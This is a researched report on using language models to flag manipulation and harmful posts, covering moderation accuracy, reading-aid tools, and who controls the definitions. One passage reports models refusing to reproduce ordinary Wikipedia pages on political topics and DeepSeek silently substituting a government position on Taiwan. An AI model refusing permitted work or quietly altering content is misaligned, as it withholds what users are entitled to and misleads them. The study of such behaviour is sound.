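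Four models judged every text under each criterion separately. The table covers only texts for which intent and instructions require opposite verdicts. It shows how often each model got both verdicts right. A model that ignored the criterion would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 25%.

| Model | Online comments | Sensitive social media posts | OpenAI's moderation examples | Chatbot conversations |
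|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

The same four models had matched the chatbot conversations' original labels, which combine several kinds of harm, 90% to 94% of the time, but that accuracy did not predict the low scores. The models were usually better at separating wording from intent. GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right on 41% to 78% of the texts where wording and intent needed different verdicts.

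Some of the low scores have causes other than a model ignoring the criterion. On the online comments, GPT-5.2 missed the intent in two-thirds of the texts with harmful intent, so it often called a text safe under both criteria. On the chatbot conversations, Gemini got both verdicts right on only 24% of texts even when intent and instructions required the same verdict, which suggests a broader disagreement with the reference labels. Stronger models have come out since, and they may separate the criteria better.

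### Reclaimed slurs and the models' own policies

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur for that group by using it with pride or affection. A tool that reacts only to the word will remove these posts along with the hateful ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) audited eight systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Four of the systems were general language models and four were built for moderation, with Perspective as a baseline. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

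The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority verdict, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. For posts containing the n-word, nearly every kappa was negative, meaning agreement was worse than chance. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both after receiving extra definitions.

Chance and Chang also compared the systems' decisions with their developers' policies. The policy for LlamaGuard 3, Meta's moderation model, prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Read faithfully, they argue, this doesn't cover reclaimed use. But LlamaGuard often flagged reclaimed posts anyway and put them in largely the same category, hate, as the derogatory ones. WildGuard, another moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post. Its documentation lists hate speech without defining it, and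 its output gives no category, so an outsider can't tell which rule it applied. (Its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts.)

The researchers then added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompts of the six systems that could use them. F1 improved for four and fell for two. They amended the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, to say that reclaimed language isn't a violation, and its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart.

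The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group in question. The basic prompt for the general models didn't mention this, but the longer one did. Some of the original disagreement, and some of the improvement, may therefore come from this information about the author rather than from the definitions.

The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer prompt, yet it became the most distinctive word in explanations of why a post containing the n-word was derogatory. The models used the policy's vocabulary whichever verdict they gave, so its presence in an explanation is weak evidence that the policy determined the verdict.

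### What carries over to manipulation

None of these studies tested manipulation flags, so their error rates don't apply directly. A general model's safety training may cover slurs and violence more than propaganda, in which case the model would more readily apply a written definition of propaganda. In Singh's test of fallacy detection, a task much closer to flagging manipulation, defining the labels in the prompt sharply reduced false alarms.

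The distinction between wording and intent still applies. An operator might tell the model to flag only deliberate deception, but it could keep flagging loaded language because the two often occur together in its training data. The same test would reveal this if it used charged but honest texts and calm but deceptive ones.

Missing context also affects both tasks. Chance and Chang expect similar failures wherever meaning depends on the speaker's relationship to a community, or on slang that changes faster than the tool. With manipulation, the missing context is often a fact about the world. For example, a definition of cherry picking doesn't include what the other studies found, so an operator who sees a wrong verdict needs to find out whether the model misread the definition or lacked the evidence.

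### Changes nobody announced

A flagger that follows its definition today may not do so next month. In 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent Perspective about 100,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*). The number it classed as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The texts and the threshold were the same, but Jigsaw had retrained the model. Jigsaw announced some updates to a mailing list and warned that scores could change without notice.

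The change also affected comparisons between other systems. A public benchmark had used Perspective to rank 37 language models by how toxic their writing was, and had scored them at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them together, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although the model itself had not changed.

General language models change in similar ways. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly asked models to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and counted refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text directly. Refusing to reproduce a page differs from flagging it as manipulative, but both depend on rules that a company can change without telling anyone.

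Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20% because of two pages. OpenAI had announced neither change. Both changes coincided with political news, but the researchers don't claim to know the cause, and GPT-4.1 often gave a page's length as its reason for refusing.

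To check that the abortion result wasn't a fluke, researchers asked GPT-4.1 to repeat several pages 100 times each. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular checks. A single run can therefore make a borderline case look like a firm rule, or miss a rule the model applies most of the time.

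Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but the systems overlapped little in what they refused most. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures. DeepSeek refused 31% of pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. These counts also exclude cases where a system intervened without refusing, such as when DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. An operator who switches models but keeps the same prompt may therefore also change the policy. OpenAI's moderation tool, the system most like a flagger, was the only one that stayed constant between published updates.

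### A test with two definitions

An operator can check whether a flagger follows its prompt by using cases on which two definitions disagree. In this invented example, the definitions are:

- charged: flag the text if it uses loaded language or an appeal to fear, even if it is accurate;
- misleading: flag the text if it would give readers a false belief, judging by the facts in an attached note.

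"Get out now or you will die" is charged but not misleading if the note shows that a wildfire is a mile away. The mayor's calm boast about the fall in burglaries is misleading but not charged if the note shows larger falls in neighbouring towns. People decide the right verdicts before seeing the model's answers, and the operator drops any case they can't agree on. The model then judges each text under each definition in a separate request, so its first answer can't influence its second.

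Suppose there are 100 such cases, with these invented results:

| Type of text | Both verdicts right | Flagged under both | Flagged under neither | Both verdicts wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged but accurate | 42 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| Calm but misleading | 14 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 40 |

The verdict changed as it should in 56 cases out of 100. It changed correctly for 70% of the charged texts but only 35% of the calm ones. The model flagged 12 accurate warnings under both definitions, which suggests that it still treats charged wording as manipulation when told not to. It also missed 18 calm texts under both, so it probably has trouble recognising a misleading claim without charged words, even when given the facts.

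The operator also needs about 100 cases on which the definitions agree, because otherwise a model that changed its verdicts at random would appear to be responding to the change in definition. Running the model twice with each definition shows how many verdicts change by chance.

A random sample of posts would be a poor substitute for these chosen cases. If the old and new definitions disagree on only 5% of ordinary posts, a model that applied the old one perfectly and ignored the new one would still be right under the new definition 95% of the time.

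Suppose the provider updates the model and the score falls from 56 to 41. On the same cases, 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the update had not affected accuracy (McNemar's test, p = 0.02). The operator should go back to the old version if possible, or revise the prompt and test it on new cases.

When a model fails the test, the earlier studies suggest checking the names of the categories, any worked examples left over from an older policy, and the order of the list. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes quick checks that need no human labels. One is to ask the model to classify examples copied word for word from its instructions, and a model that gets those wrong isn't ready for harder cases.

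The operator should repeat the test on a schedule as well as after each known update, because providers don't announce every change. This needn't cost much, since each run needs only a few hundred short requests. Dai and colleagues paid about $55 each time they ran their 3,121 long pages through GPT-4.1.

### What to record with each flag

Someone whose post received a flag in March may ask in October why it did. By then the operator may have changed the prompt, and the provider may have changed the model. To explain the flag, the operator needs a record from the time that includes:

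- the exact version of the model, since its public name may stay the same when its behaviour changes;
- the full prompt, including worked examples and any information about the account;
- the taxonomy, with its definitions in the order in which the model received them;
- the threshold, along with the score if there was one;
- the date and time.

The operator should include account information in the record because it could act as a source cue. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the account's name, biography, country and number of followers. The operator should also keep the text exactly as the model received it. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each comment, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its documentation didn't mention this limit.

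A record can also include the rule the model cites for its verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked models to follow each decision with exact quotations from the relevant parts of the policy. A simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the version of the policy in force at the time, and the person who received the flag can dispute a specific sentence. But a quotation chosen after the decision may not be the real reason for it.

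With a complete record, the operator can rerun the post and change one thing at a time. If the old model with the new prompt no longer flags it, the policy change explains the difference. If the new model with the old prompt doesn't flag it either, the update would have removed the flag even without a new policy. (Who is entitled to change the policy is a separate question.)

A post can be rerun only if the old model is still available. An operator can keep a copy of an open model, but a company can withdraw a hosted one, as Jigsaw is about to do with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study its behaviour. If the score for any other comment is disputed after 31 December, the publisher will have only its own records to rely on.

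## Choosing how a flag affects what readers see

A flag's consequences depend on what a tool does with it. A browser extension might underline a sentence for one reader who asked for help, while a platform might remove the whole post. The more a flag affects what people read, the more evidence it should require and the more chance the writer should have to respond.

The table lists seven uses of a flag, from the least power over the reader to the most. The costs are invented. The earlier threshold rule turns each cost into a minimum probability, so a cost of 4 means acting only when the probability is above 4/5.

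| Use of the flag | Cost of a false alarm (a miss = 1) | Act only above | Remedy for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight on request | 0.2 | 17% | The reader dismisses it |
| Automatic highlight | 1 | 50% | The reader turns it off, and the writer can attach a reply |
| Question about the passage | 1 | 50% | Same as for an automatic highlight |
| Rewritten passage | 3 | 75% | The reader restores the original, and the writer can report a changed meaning |
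| Warning label | 4 | 80% | The platform tells the writer and shows their reply beside the label |
| Reduced distribution | 9 | 90% | The platform tells the writer why and offers a quick appeal to a person |
| Removal | 20 | 95% | A person decides before the removal, and someone else hears any appeal |

Telling the writer about a flag is especially important when a platform reduces the post's distribution, because the writer may otherwise never find out. An extension's private highlights can hurt a writer's reputation almost as much as a public label if millions of people install the extension.

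The evidence a flag needs also depends on its effect. A highlight for loaded language only has to identify that language correctly. A platform that removes a post for manipulation needs to know that the post misleads people or exploits a weakness, which a technique label doesn't show. Churchill's 1940 speech might deserve many highlights, but they wouldn't justify a warning label.

### Highlights

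*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes an extension that highlights five kinds of fallacy when the reader clicks a button. The extension also suggests web searches about each highlighted passage, summarises some of the results, and offers questions to think about.

The researchers told users that the tool was 84% accurate at identifying fallacies, but this figure is a poor guide to how many highlights would be right on a real forum. They had tested the model, Llama 3 8B, on 531 fallacies from a collection based largely on student quizzes and 99 statements of scientific fact. The published counts imply that it flagged 519 of these texts, only four of which were facts. The 84% is the share of those 519 for which it named the right fallacy. The test included no sound arguments that resembled fallacies, which are the most likely source of false alarms in a debate.

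Eighteen people then read one Reddit debate with the tool and another without it. They had 15 minutes each time to pick the two most dubious passages and write comments to inform later readers. They started an average of 4.1 searches with the tool and 2.9 without it, a statistically significant difference. But they seem to have opened fewer sources with the tool. The links they opened from Google and from the tool's own summaries add up to about 1.6 per person with the tool and 2.6 without it. With only 18 people, that drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that more searching doesn't always lead to more careful checking.

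The tool didn't significantly reduce mental workload, and people were equally satisfied with their comments with or without it. The study measured what people did and how they felt about it, not whether their comments were right. Few people opened the explanations of the fallacies during the task, mostly because they had already seen them in the walkthrough. Participants tended to treat a highlight as a general sign of trouble.

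*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes another extension, which automatically highlights possible fallacies in news articles and offers counterarguments and links. Its explanations use tentative wording such as "This may be an example of...". Fifty people recruited online spent about 24 minutes reading examples and completing a survey. They rated the tool's detection of fallacies 4.1 out of 5 and its annotations 4.2. Their answers to questions about the language model, including whether they trusted its results, averaged 3.7. Five experts also tried the tool for about half an hour each and mostly liked it, though one warned that corrections can provoke a backlash.

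These ratings don't show that the flags were right. In one example, which Fan and colleagues present as a success, Skeptik flagged a sentence in an *Economist* article about Iowa's caucuses, the local meetings where party members choose candidates. It marked "Extreme cold during Iowa's fearsome winters can worsen the problem" as part of a hasty generalisation. But the problem was low attendance, and it is reasonable to think that a blizzard keeps people at home.

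Fan and colleagues also ran the tool on 3,825 articles that trained analysts had rated for reliability. Less reliable articles tended to have more flags per 1,000 words (the correlation between reliability and flag rate was −0.30). This is some evidence that the tool detects something relevant, but it doesn't show that any particular flag is correct. They acknowledge that they haven't proved the flagged fallacies were really there.

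Newer tools haven't yet filled this gap. *Propasafe-Hybrid* (2026) describes an extension that colours sentences by its confidence that they are propaganda, but the user study is only planned.

### Questions and rewrites

A tool can ask readers a question instead of naming a fault. *FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for fallacies unprompted and shows a question beside the passage, worded so as not to suggest an answer. The paper argues that existing browser extensions that use a language model to process web pages or users' text wait for the user to act. A related paper, *The Proactive Gap* (Kronhardt, Lehnert and colleagues, 2025), screened 951 listings in the Chrome and Firefox extension stores and found 34 such extensions.

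In a preliminary test, 16 high-school students found FallacyCheck easy to use and felt that the questions helped them think critically. They generally wouldn't have asked these questions themselves. The test doesn't show whether the students reached better answers.

When a tool flags a sound argument by mistake, showing readers a question probably does less harm than labeling the argument manipulative. "What else could explain the fall in crime?" is worth asking even if the argument is sound. But questions can still create bias if a tool asks them mostly about one party's articles, because readers will examine that party's claims more closely.

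Rewriting gives the tool much more power. *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) describes an extension for news sites and X that highlights manipulative wording and offers to rewrite the text in neutral language or hide the post. The reader can restore the original with one click. An automatic mode covers each new post while the model works, then rewrites or hides it, so readers see the original only if they ask for it.

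Kang and colleagues favoured precision over recall because they think false alarms damage trust more than misses do. They tested how well the tool identified which of 14 techniques appeared in each news article. Its precision was 63%, and the reported F1 of 0.53 implies a recall of about 46%. More than a third of its labels were wrong according to the human annotators, even though the test didn't require it to find the right sentence. By the invented standards in the table, this precision is high enough for a highlight but not for a rewrite.

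Nobody has tested the quality of Vigil's rewrites. Kang and colleagues know of no benchmark for it and have not yet run a user study. Suppose a witness writes "Soldiers burned our homes" and the tool changes it to "Homes were damaged in the fighting." The new version is calmer, but it omits who burned the homes and that they did so deliberately. A mark on the page shows that the text has changed, but readers have little reason to restore the original if the neutral version seems complete. Showing both versions side by side would be safer.

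### When readers learn the tool's answer

The Media Bias Detector charts how much news outlets cover each topic, along with the tone and political lean that a model assigned to their articles. It doesn't mark individual sentences. Wang and colleagues asked 150 news consumers, balanced by political party, the same questions before and after they used the tool.

Participants' answers moved towards the tool's. At first, those who knew the *Wall Street Journal* were almost evenly split on whether its economic coverage favoured Democrats, Republicans or neither. Afterwards, 101 of the 150 called it neutral, as the tool did. The number who thought economic news was generally negative fell from 104 to 61. The number who correctly said that Fox News had covered President Biden's age more than the *New York Times* rose from 107 to 127.

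Anyone could check the answer about Biden's age by counting articles. But whether coverage is neutral depends on the model's judgement, and the researchers counted answers as correct if they matched it. The participants had also looked up these answers in the tool during the session. So the study shows that people can absorb a tool's conclusions, whether or not those conclusions are right. The participants' general views about media bias didn't change significantly.

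The researchers measured trust separately and found that about half the participants trusted the labels "mostly" and another third "somewhat". Learning that AI had produced the labels made no difference on average, but learning that people had checked them raised trust. However, the checkers judged whether the model's answers were reasonable instead of labelling the articles independently. Like the annotators who saw a model's suggestions in Sahitaj and colleagues' study, they may have been swayed by the model's answers. Readers who are told that people checked the labels may therefore overestimate how rigorous the check was.

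Thirteen experts in media, communications and politics also compared the Media Bias Detector with the tools they normally use. They rated the two similarly on most measures, including whether each encouraged them to think critically, but found the detector's numbers more useful for comparing outlets.

### Wrong flags and missing flags

A high error rate matters because readers may believe wrong flags. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to adopt an AI's verdict on whether a post was credible, even when their own judgement had been right and the AI's was wrong. In another study they cite, users of a fact-checking system tended to trust it even when its predictions were wrong.

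Both studies tested verdicts about truth or credibility. A highlight that only names a technique makes a weaker claim, so it may have less influence, but readers can easily treat it as a verdict about truth. Three of the 18 people who tried Iffy-Or-Not admitted to dismissing something as false because it contained a fallacy, although the tool had warned them against this. A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad, and when the flag is wrong, the conclusion may also be well supported.

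An explanation might help readers notice that a label is wrong, or it might make the wrong label more convincing. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied how a language model's labels and explanations influence people's judgements of news. It always showed the label and the explanation together, so it can't separate their effects. Participants read snippets averaging 77 words, so they couldn't find counterevidence later in the article.

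Missing flags can mislead people too. Lim and colleagues describe the implied truth effect, in which people overestimate the accuracy of unlabelled content when other content carries warnings. One of their participants worried that readers would assume everything outside the highlights was fine. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for manipulation highlights, but it could be serious. A tool with 46% recall would leave more than half the manipulative passages unmarked. An article that misleads by leaving facts out might have no highlights and look more trustworthy than an honest but emotional one.

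Lim and colleagues suggest encouraging people to read the text first, then showing the highlights after a short delay. Earlier research found that delays can make people think more analytically and rely less on AI, but also that people dislike them. Reading first also carries a risk, because people can be slow to change their minds once they have formed an opinion. Lim and colleagues haven't tested the redesign.

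### Can readers check a flag themselves?

Skeptik and Vigil both rely on readers to catch their mistakes. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested how well people recognise fallacies without a tool. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational materials and had language models write four emotional versions of each. Some versions added a personal story or a vivid image, and others replaced ordinary words with loaded ones. Three people judged each of the 1,000 texts, choosing one of five fallacies or "none". All the judges were native English speakers with some higher education.

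People named the fallacies with an F1 of 0.56 in the original arguments and an average of about 0.48 in the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments they recognised as fallacious fell less, from about 91% to 86%. The emotional versions were only slightly more convincing, by 0.04 standard deviations, so people who failed to name a fallacy weren't necessarily persuaded by it.

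Part of the drop may have come from changes to the arguments. In an earlier check, which included some models and methods that the researchers later excluded, 89% of the rewrites kept the original reasoning. People who felt fear while reading did especially badly, with an F1 of 0.28 compared with 0.44 for those who felt no emotion. But the researchers didn't control who felt afraid, so the frightening arguments may have been harder.

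All the original arguments were fallacious, so someone who called everything a fallacy would have recognised every one. The experiment therefore can't show how often readers would spot a false alarm on a sound argument. But it does give a reason not to rely on them, because they may be worst at spotting the most common kind of false alarm. People struggled most with emotional text, and loaded language was the most common false alarm when Sharma and colleagues tested language models on news sentences.

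### Forethought's proposal

In December 2025, the research organisation Forethought proposed a more ambitious reading aid called rhetoric highlighting. It would underline misleading passages wherever people read, with one-line explanations and links to sources, and readers could hide any category of flag. It would work in five steps:

1. Break the text into explicit and implied claims.
2. Find the relevant passages in any works it cites, along with other background information.
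3. Run classifiers that look for different kinds of rhetorical problem.
4. Estimate how serious each possible problem is.
5. Choose which problems to show, based on their severity, how clear the flag would be and whether it would repeat others.

Some Iffy-Or-Not users complained that the page was cluttered. Showing only selected flags would reduce the clutter, but it would leave some known problems unmarked, and readers might assume those passages were fine. Displaying the number of hidden flags could reduce this risk.

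Forethought estimates the cost for someone who reads 30 pages of 20 sentences in an hour. If the tool makes five 1,000-token calls to a model for each of these 600 sentences, an hour of reading takes 3 million tokens. At the prices of the time, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. This is too much for most people to pay for everything they read, but readers of the same article can share the cost. Even at $100 an hour, checking one page would cost about $3.30, which is trivial for an article with 10,000 readers, though they would all see the same mistakes.

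The larger hope is that tools like this would encourage honest writing. A columnist who expects readers to see a flag on a distorted quotation has a reason to quote fairly, and could check a draft with the same tool before publishing it. But this works only if honest articles get noticeably fewer flags. The honest 40-sentence article in the earlier example got four flags on average. With 80% recall, an article of the same length with five manipulative sentences would get seven or eight. That difference is a weak penalty for dishonesty, and a writer could reduce it by making the same misleading points in calmer language.

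The proposal left the risks to a later article, and Forethought has since published two that discuss them in general terms. *The good, the bad and the ugly* covers both accidental harm to people's understanding of the world and deliberate interference with it. *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a tool could become hard to replace after gaining trust it didn't deserve, and that people who rely on AI tools could gradually lose their ability to reason critically. Neither article tests rhetoric highlighting or sets an acceptable error rate for it.

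### Do flags teach critical reading or replace it?

Readers who repeatedly see statements flagged for the same technique may learn to notice it on their own. Several Iffy-Or-Not users felt this was happening, and one said that over time they could identify such statements without the tool. This resembles inoculation, in which people practise on weakened examples of manipulation to resist stronger ones later.

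The opposing argument is that if the tool always finds the suspicious sentence, the reader never has to search for it. In Lim and colleagues' study, the people who least enjoyed effortful thinking used the tool's features most. The tool may have helped those who needed it most, or given them an easy way to avoid the effort.

The most direct evidence comes from *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025), which studied a tool that detects propaganda, explains the technique and provides context. The tool helped, but the benefit didn't last, and the paper calls for more than a single session. Repeated use might work better, or it might make people more dependent on the tool.

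Teaching may need a different design, because a highlight shows learners where the mistake is, while a tutor can let them find it themselves. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LFTutor, which teaches people about fallacies by asking them questions about their own reasoning. It did better than ordinary language models in automatic and human evaluations, but these results don't show that the lessons last or help people read the news.

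The studies so far suggest that flags can make people pay more attention and search more while the tool is on. They provide little evidence that people become better at judging arguments, and the best available evidence on lasting benefits is discouraging. The user studies also don't show that flags weaken people's existing skills, an effect that would take much longer to measure.

A better study would give readers both sound and fallacious arguments, and include some deliberate mistakes in the flags. Otherwise, overall accuracy could be misleading. Suppose readers judge ten arguments of each kind. Without flags, they correctly judge eight of the sound ones and six of the fallacious ones, or 14 out of 20. A tool then flags eight of the fallacious arguments and two of the sound ones. Readers who simply copied the flags would get 16 right, so the tool would seem to have improved their judgement.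 But they would get all four of the tool's mistakes wrong, when they would probably have got about three of those right on their own. A second test a few weeks later, with new arguments and no flags, would show whether they had learned anything. If they had only copied the tool, their scores would fall back to about 14.

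## Deciding who controls the definition

Suppose a city government runs an online forum and adopts a flagger that defines manipulation as "language that undermines confidence in public services". The flagger could flag a resident who writes "The council hid the lead tests from us", even if the council did hide them. Annotators could agree almost every time on which posts fit this definition, and the model could apply it equally to all residents. The flagger would then score very well on the usual accuracy tests.

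If a city used its control of the definition of manipulation to protect itself, that would be definition capture. But capture is easier to allege than to prove. If a flagger marks the mayor's critics more often than her allies, the cause could be a badly worded prompt or an unintended bias in the training examples. Those examples may have come mostly from the critics' newsletters, much as the Propaganda Techniques Corpus drew mostly on right-wing outlets. Or the flagger may belong to a group that openly supports the mayor, in which case readers can discount its flags.

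A pattern in the flags is capture if someone who benefits from it chose it, or kept it after learning about it. An openly partisan flagger can also become an instrument of capture if people can't refuse it, for instance because a city makes it a condition of posting. How people respond when someone reports the problem is often the best evidence, because those who made an honest mistake usually have little reason to defend it.

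### Eight points of control

Control over a definition is spread across many people, and each could bend it in a different way.

| Who has control | How capture could happen | What trace it would leave | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy authors | They leave out a technique that their own side relies on | A category fits only one side's texts | Published definitions and a log of changes |
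| Compilers of source lists | They list opponents' outlets and exempt similar allies | Outlets with the same kind of owner get different labels | Written criteria and a reason for each listing |
| Annotators | Their employer recruits from one camp | Outsiders who relabel the texts disagree along party lines | Annotators from opposing camps |
| Model developer | It trains the model to protect a government or company | Verdicts on one subject ignore the written definition | Comparison with other developers' models |
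| Policy writer | They add an exception for an ally | Flags change suddenly after an edit | A saved copy of every version and a second person's approval |
| Platform | It enforces the rule only against critics | Identical posts get different treatment | Appeals and outside audits |
| Funder | It threatens to withdraw money over unwelcome results | Studies go unpublished or change after funding talks | Several funders and a contractual right to publish |
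| State | It orders, buys or punishes a definition | Investigations or contract terms follow unwelcome ratings | Courts and public records of official requests |

Most of these traces also have innocent explanations, so an investigator needs more than one trace. For instance, a sudden change in flags could come from an edited policy prompt or an unannounced model update.

Capture at one point can spread to others. For example, ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check shaped both the Propaganda Techniques Corpus and the expert benchmark that Wenzel Neves and colleagues used, and some models may have memorised those ratings. There is no sign that anyone has captured the website, but if someone did, the corpus, the benchmark and the models could all change together, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

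An operator can also import a government's views without wanting to. In Dai and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek favoured the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. A foreign newspaper that built a flagger on the model might never notice this bias.

### A leaked Chinese database

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 texts for a language model that flags content sensitive to the Chinese government. The model's instructions gave the highest priority to sensitive topics in politics, social life and the military, and specifically targeted political satire. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from business owners. Such complaints can be true, so the system screened for disfavoured speech whether or not it misled anyone.

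The database listed its purpose as "public opinion work", a term that in China covers censorship and propaganda, but it didn't list its creators. The leak is therefore strong evidence of what they wanted to find, but much weaker evidence of which office ordered the system or how widely anyone used it.

### American pressure on organisations that rate the media

NewsGuard is an American company that rates the reliability of news websites for readers, advertisers and AI developers. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, demanded NewsGuard's records. According to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary that sides with NewsGuard, the demand had 31 parts and covered nearly everything the company had produced or received since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages and sued in February 2026. The FTC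 withdrew the demand on 17 April.

The FTC also put a condition on a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, forbidding the combined company from using third-party news ratings. Settlements with three other advertising groups contain similar restrictions. MediaPost reports that the settlements stop the groups from considering whether a publication follows "journalistic standards". R Street notes that the merger condition wasn't in the first draft and the FTC added it after a long complaint from Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score.

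The FTC has a different account. Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026) reports that the agency was investigating alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier accused NewsGuard of treating left-leaning outlets too leniently. When NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand, the agency replied that the demand wouldn't deter an ordinary speaker and that NewsGuard hadn't linked it to anything the company had published.

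A judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, and NewsGuard asked an appeals court in June to reverse that decision. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm, but there seems to be no ruling yet. The restrictions on advertisers are documented, but the claim that the FTC was punishing NewsGuard for its opinions is still an allegation.

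The evidence of retaliation is stronger in the case of Media Matters, a left-wing group that had reported on advertisements appearing next to antisemitic posts on X. The FTC demanded its records too. A district court blocked the demand after finding that it was probably retaliation for the report, as the law blog Notice & Comment explains. In October 2025, the appeals court voted 2–1 to leave that order in place during the appeal. The district court's finding is preliminary, but it is much better evidence than a complaint.

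Conservatives have made the opposite accusation, that officials and disinformation researchers worked together to suppress conservative speech. One lawsuit making this accusation against researchers was dismissed in July 2026. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that the suit had already succeeded in censoring the researchers. Whichever side is right, an investigation or lawsuit can place a heavy burden on people who rate speech, even if it never produces a ruling against them.

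### An advocacy group's propaganda count

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line against Iran, Russia and China. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that 57% of the responses cited "state-aligned propaganda".

This figure depends on a list of outlets that FDD's own regional experts compiled. They exempted the BBC because it has editorial freedom despite its public funding. They included Al Jazeera because of its Qatari state funding, its ties to the ruling family and the lack of press freedom in Qatar. These factors are reasonable to consider, but the experts judged the outlets rather than the articles the models cited, so an accurate Al Jazeera report on a ceasefire would count as propaganda.

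The list also includes Chinese embassies and China's foreign ministry. One of the neutral questions was "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?" A model that cited the ministry would be using the best available source, but its answer would still add to the propaganda count.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. FDD says the models cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time, a total of 228 citations. But if each of the three models answered all 180 questions, there were about 540 answers, and 52% of those would be about 280. The 52% may be the share of questions for which at least one model cited Al Jazeera, and the 57% may also be a share of questions rather than answers. When the researchers sent questions through the developers' programming interfaces instead of the chat apps, the share of Gaza questions with an Al Jazeera citation fell from 70% to 45%.

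None of this shows capture. FDD published its criteria, source list, questions and data, so a critic can recount without Al Jazeera. FDD is open about its viewpoint, though its headline is somewhat misleading. However, it also wants AI companies to give such outlets lower priority, and the government to make its suppliers show that their systems don't favour those outlets. If officials adopted FDD's list for this purpose, one group's definition could affect what millions of people see, though most of them would never have heard of FDD.

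### Meta changes who judges

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes on posts that users write and rate. President Trump, who had often complained about fact-checking, was inaugurated less than two weeks later. The timing makes political motives plausible but doesn't prove them, since Meta also had commercial reasons to drop a costly and unpopular programme.

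Meta made the change openly, but it still replaced the judges for all its American users without needing anyone else's agreement. Outsiders also can't easily check who has gained from the change. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its notes data or algorithm.

### The law in December 2026

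The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates what online services do to their users' posts, but it doesn't define or ban manipulation. Under Article 17, a service that removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account for breaking its rules must tell the user which rule and facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Article 20 gives users of all but the smallest platforms at least six months to complain free of charge, and platforms can't let software alone decide complaints. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, though its decision isn't binding.

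These duties would cover a platform that demoted a post because a flagger labeled it manipulative. They probably wouldn't cover a browser extension that underlined the same post for one reader, because the extension doesn't host or restrict it.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and civic debate and harm to freedom of expression. A platform could cite the first risk as a reason to flag more and the second as a reason to flag less, so the law leaves it a lot of discretion. These platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data.

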